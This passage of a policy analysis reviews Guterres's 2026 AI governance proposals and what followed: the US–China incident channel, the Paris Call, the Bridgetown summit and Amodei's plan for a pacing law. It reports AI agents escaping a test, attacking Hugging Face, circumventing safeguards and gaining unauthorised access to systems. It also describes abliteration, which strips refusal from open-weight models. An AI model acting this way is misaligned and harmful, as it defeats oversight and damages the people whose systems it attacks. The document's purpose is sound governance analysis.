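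His advisory body had made a more careful count in 2024, covering seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe's convention and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none, which left 75 in at least one. Even if all 75 had come to Geneva in July, 88 of the 163 delegations would have been newcomers by this measure. Guterres's larger point therefore holds, whatever the basis for his figure of 111.

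A delegation can attend a meeting without having influence. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken nearly 14 hours, most of a two-day meeting. States also represent people imperfectly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and a government may not represent its own citizens' views.

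But many governments have good reasons to want to take part. Oweke compares their interest in the Dialogue to their push for a UN tax convention and for a forum where indebted countries can work together. In both cases, poorer countries were trying to change arrangements that richer ones had largely designed, and had found this slow and painful. They would rather help write the rules on AI before they are settled. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the UN credit for basing its AI work on human rights, which a deal between two rival powers might well leave out.

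The UN's universal membership helps with some rules much more than others. Limits on training frontier models need the consent of the few countries where companies train them, and a hundred more signatories would not make up for the absence of the United States. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a handful of companies and their host governments could slow AI down, but that the UN could make sure the rest of the world was "not simply the track that the AI race is run on". Other countries matter more for incident reports, because rogue AI agents can attack a bank anywhere, and for tracking chips, because traders can resell them through any country that does not keep records. Tests in local languages also need people who speak them.

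## What has come of Guterres's proposals since the speech?

Within four days of Guterres's address, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but did so at a summit in Washington, without the UN. His main proposal, the AI Risk Management Framework, moved more slowly. In late November, with little more than five weeks left in office, he was still asking governments to begin discussing it.

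| Proposal | How far it had got | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, apparently not yet built in mid-November | Both governments |
| Paris Call on AI safety | Signed in November, with no penalties | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Urged in September and again in November | Guterres |
| A buyer's right to cut off a model | Urged in November | Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados |
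| A law to pace frontier AI | Proposed in November | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | More talks until 2028, which may or may not produce binding rules | Parties to the 1980 weapons convention |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States proposed a system to flag AI incidents that threaten national security. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

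Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their three-day summit. On 26 September both governments said they would establish the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

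The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the technology. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", meaning "super intelligence", and said the two leaders had agreed on that term. China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Both governments presumably mean the same systems, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But the different names suggest that they had probably not settled what counts as an incident.

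凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese report based on Phoenix Television, says that Bessent told a dinner in New York on 11 November that he hoped to build the channel with China, and to exchange standards for testing models, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

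A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese electricity network, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick call would let Washington explain what had happened and tell Chinese engineers what to look for.

But the same call would reveal that an American company had lost track of its agents, and perhaps also what those agents could do. Each government would be tempted to wait until it was certain, but the agents in the July attack did most of their damage within days. The two sides therefore need a rule for when to call that leaves little room for judgement, such as calling after any unauthorised entry by one country's AI systems into computers in the other country. Bessent has said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious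 incidents involving its own models.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, and asked them to sign a statement. It is a "call" in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but the text is the same. The signatories made three main commitments:

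1. They will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, so that people can compare them.
2. They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will keep the means to shut a model down. Governments recognise that the law must make clear who answers for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
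3. They will share information about serious incidents and build systems for rapid alerts. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

The promise about shutdowns is the most useful because it also applies during training and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which many existing laws would not cover. However, the promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it does not apply to copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

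The signatories mention another problem with those copies, called "abliteration". Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that 13 open chat models each represented refusal as one direction among the numbers a model computes while it works. Anyone who has the weights can find that direction and edit it out, after which the model answers most harmful requests and is otherwise almost unchanged. The developers who signed in Paris "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it, but do not say how they would do so.

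The commitment on outside testing is weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators a few days of access could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to change anything.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because the text has no deadline or penalty, and nobody has agreed on a level of danger at which development must stop. In Seoul in 2024, companies at least promised to set such levels for themselves.

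The list of signatories has grown, which probably explains why the published counts differ. Stanciuc named six countries and ten companies on 10 November. The Dutch government's list from the same day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed at the start, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

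The Paris Call covers much of what Guterres asked of the leading AI countries, including shared information on risks, cooperation on testing and common safeguards. However, it gives oversight to national authorities and contains nothing about pacing. The efforts it lists as its basis include the G7's work on AI, the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and a call led by Norway and Finland for control of frontier AI. The Security Council meeting, which France had called, is the only UN item on the list. Guterres's address, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are not included.

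### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and the government of Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its organisers had expected about 150 participants, in person and online, but more than 250 took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. They came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Global Issues had reported beforehand that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts would attend. Experts usually cannot make commitments on their government's behalf.

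At the summit, Guterres issued "a call from Bridgetown" for states to begin discussing the framework. He listed the six elements it should contain, including support for countries that need help and common approaches to testing. In the reported remarks, he did not announce a chair, a draft or a date for the first discussion.

No state appears to have committed to negotiating. Neither allAfrica nor Xinhua names one, and the UN had planned the summit without a negotiated outcome, hoping instead for pledges and calls to action. A government could therefore send a minister without first deciding what it would accept, so attendance is weak evidence of support for the framework.

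According to Xinhua, the summit's "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity" mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of AI chips.

The chip pools are a modest and practical idea. If the 15 members of the Caribbean Community shared one cluster equally, each could use all of it for about three and a half weeks a year. That could be enough time to test several open models before a ministry adopted one, but it would be far too little to train a frontier model.

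Mottley spoke for the buyers of AI. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay for the damage when one of its agents breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" for that company's models. She said yes to both. She thought the horse had "already bolted", and that power would stay concentrated unless governments were prepared to pass laws against it.

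A right to cut off an AI system would protect a country from a product it has bought. For example, if a system in the Barbadian tax office began to behave strangely, officials could stop it without waiting for a company abroad to agree. They would also need a way to keep the office running without it, which is harder to arrange than an off switch. The switch would not protect the bank from agents in a foreign data centre, which could attack whether or not Barbados was a customer.

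Payment matters more to the bank. A Barbadian court could order an American company to pay, but if the company had no assets on the island, the bank would need an American court to enforce the order. The governments that signed in Paris recognised the problem of cross-border harm but did not promise a solution. An agreement to enforce one another's judgments in such cases would help small countries a great deal without requiring anyone to inspect a model.

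Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in a video message that AI was in some respects outrunning "the speed of safety". He also wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Both views may be right, though Microsoft would profit from AI's faster spread.

The organisers had excluded military AI from the discussions. Guterres raised it anyway, saying it was "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. Two days earlier, the weapons conference in Geneva had ended without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

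### Amodei's plan for a law

Dario Amodei made the most specific proposal of the autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring frontier AI companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

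The first three measures resemble Guterres's requests for testing, common safeguards and independent oversight, but Amodei would make them compulsory. The power to block training goes well beyond anything in the reports of Guterres's address.

The waiting period puts a number on "responsible pacing", which Guterres never did. It is meant to slow the feedback loop that worries many developers, in which each model speeds up work on the next. If a company needs six months for each generation of models, a 90-day wait could stretch that to nine months, so three years would bring four generations instead of six. The real delay would probably be shorter, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. Evaluators would have two or three months to look for problems, compared with the six days METR had at OpenAI.

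A national law would also be much easier to enforce than a UN framework, since a government can fine its own companies and inspect their offices, but it would bind only companies within that country's reach. All 193 UN members could join Guterres's framework without any company having to change what it does. The two would complement each other if countries with frontier AI companies passed laws like Amodei's and the framework made their tests and incident reports comparable.

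Amodei's plan faces opposition in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

### What would have happened without the speech?

Most of what has happened since the speech would probably have happened without it. Bessent had announced the American proposal to China two days before Guterres spoke, and Amodei had published the first part of his plan ten days before. The Norwegian and Finnish text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came out on 21 September with about 20 countries already backing it. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it.

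These efforts, like Guterres's speech, were a response to the summer's incidents. The Norwegian and Finnish call refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining access to real-world systems without permission, and Amodei's September essay cites the attack on Hugging Face.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, and that the Bridgetown summit built on this momentum. Guterres's final address can explain little of that number, since most leaders had surely written their speeches before they heard it. His nine years of raising the subject may have had more influence, but nobody can measure that.

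Guterres had much more to do with the summit itself. The UN was one of its hosts, and his framework was on its agenda. But some participants credited others. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the call by Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Fewer governments have visibly taken up the framework than any of his other proposals, though it is the only one that would probably not exist without him.

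### The year after Guterres

Guterres asked states to develop the framework within a year, and his successor will lead the UN's staff for nearly all of that time. If governments want formal talks under the General Assembly, they will need to pass a resolution on who negotiates, where and by when. After the Global Digital Compact, they took eleven months to agree on such details for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. At that pace, talks on the framework would start at about the time Guterres's one-year deadline expires.

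Governments could save time by using meetings already scheduled, such as the consultations before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and the later review of the Compact.

Much depends on the next Secretary-General, whom the Security Council had still not chosen in early December. Three of the first candidates have some record on AI. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, was the UN's human rights chief in 2021 when she called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who led the UN's trade and development agency, said in 2025 that countries should create a global AI framework together. Rafael Grossi of Argentina has run the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres once held up as a model for AI, and has promoted nuclear power for data centres.

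Grynspan's position is the closest to Guterres's framework, and Bachelet's was stricter than anything he asked for in September. Grossi knows more than either of them about how inspectors work and how governments resist them. But every candidate needs to avoid a veto from the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, so they all have good reason to say little about the framework before the Security Council decides.
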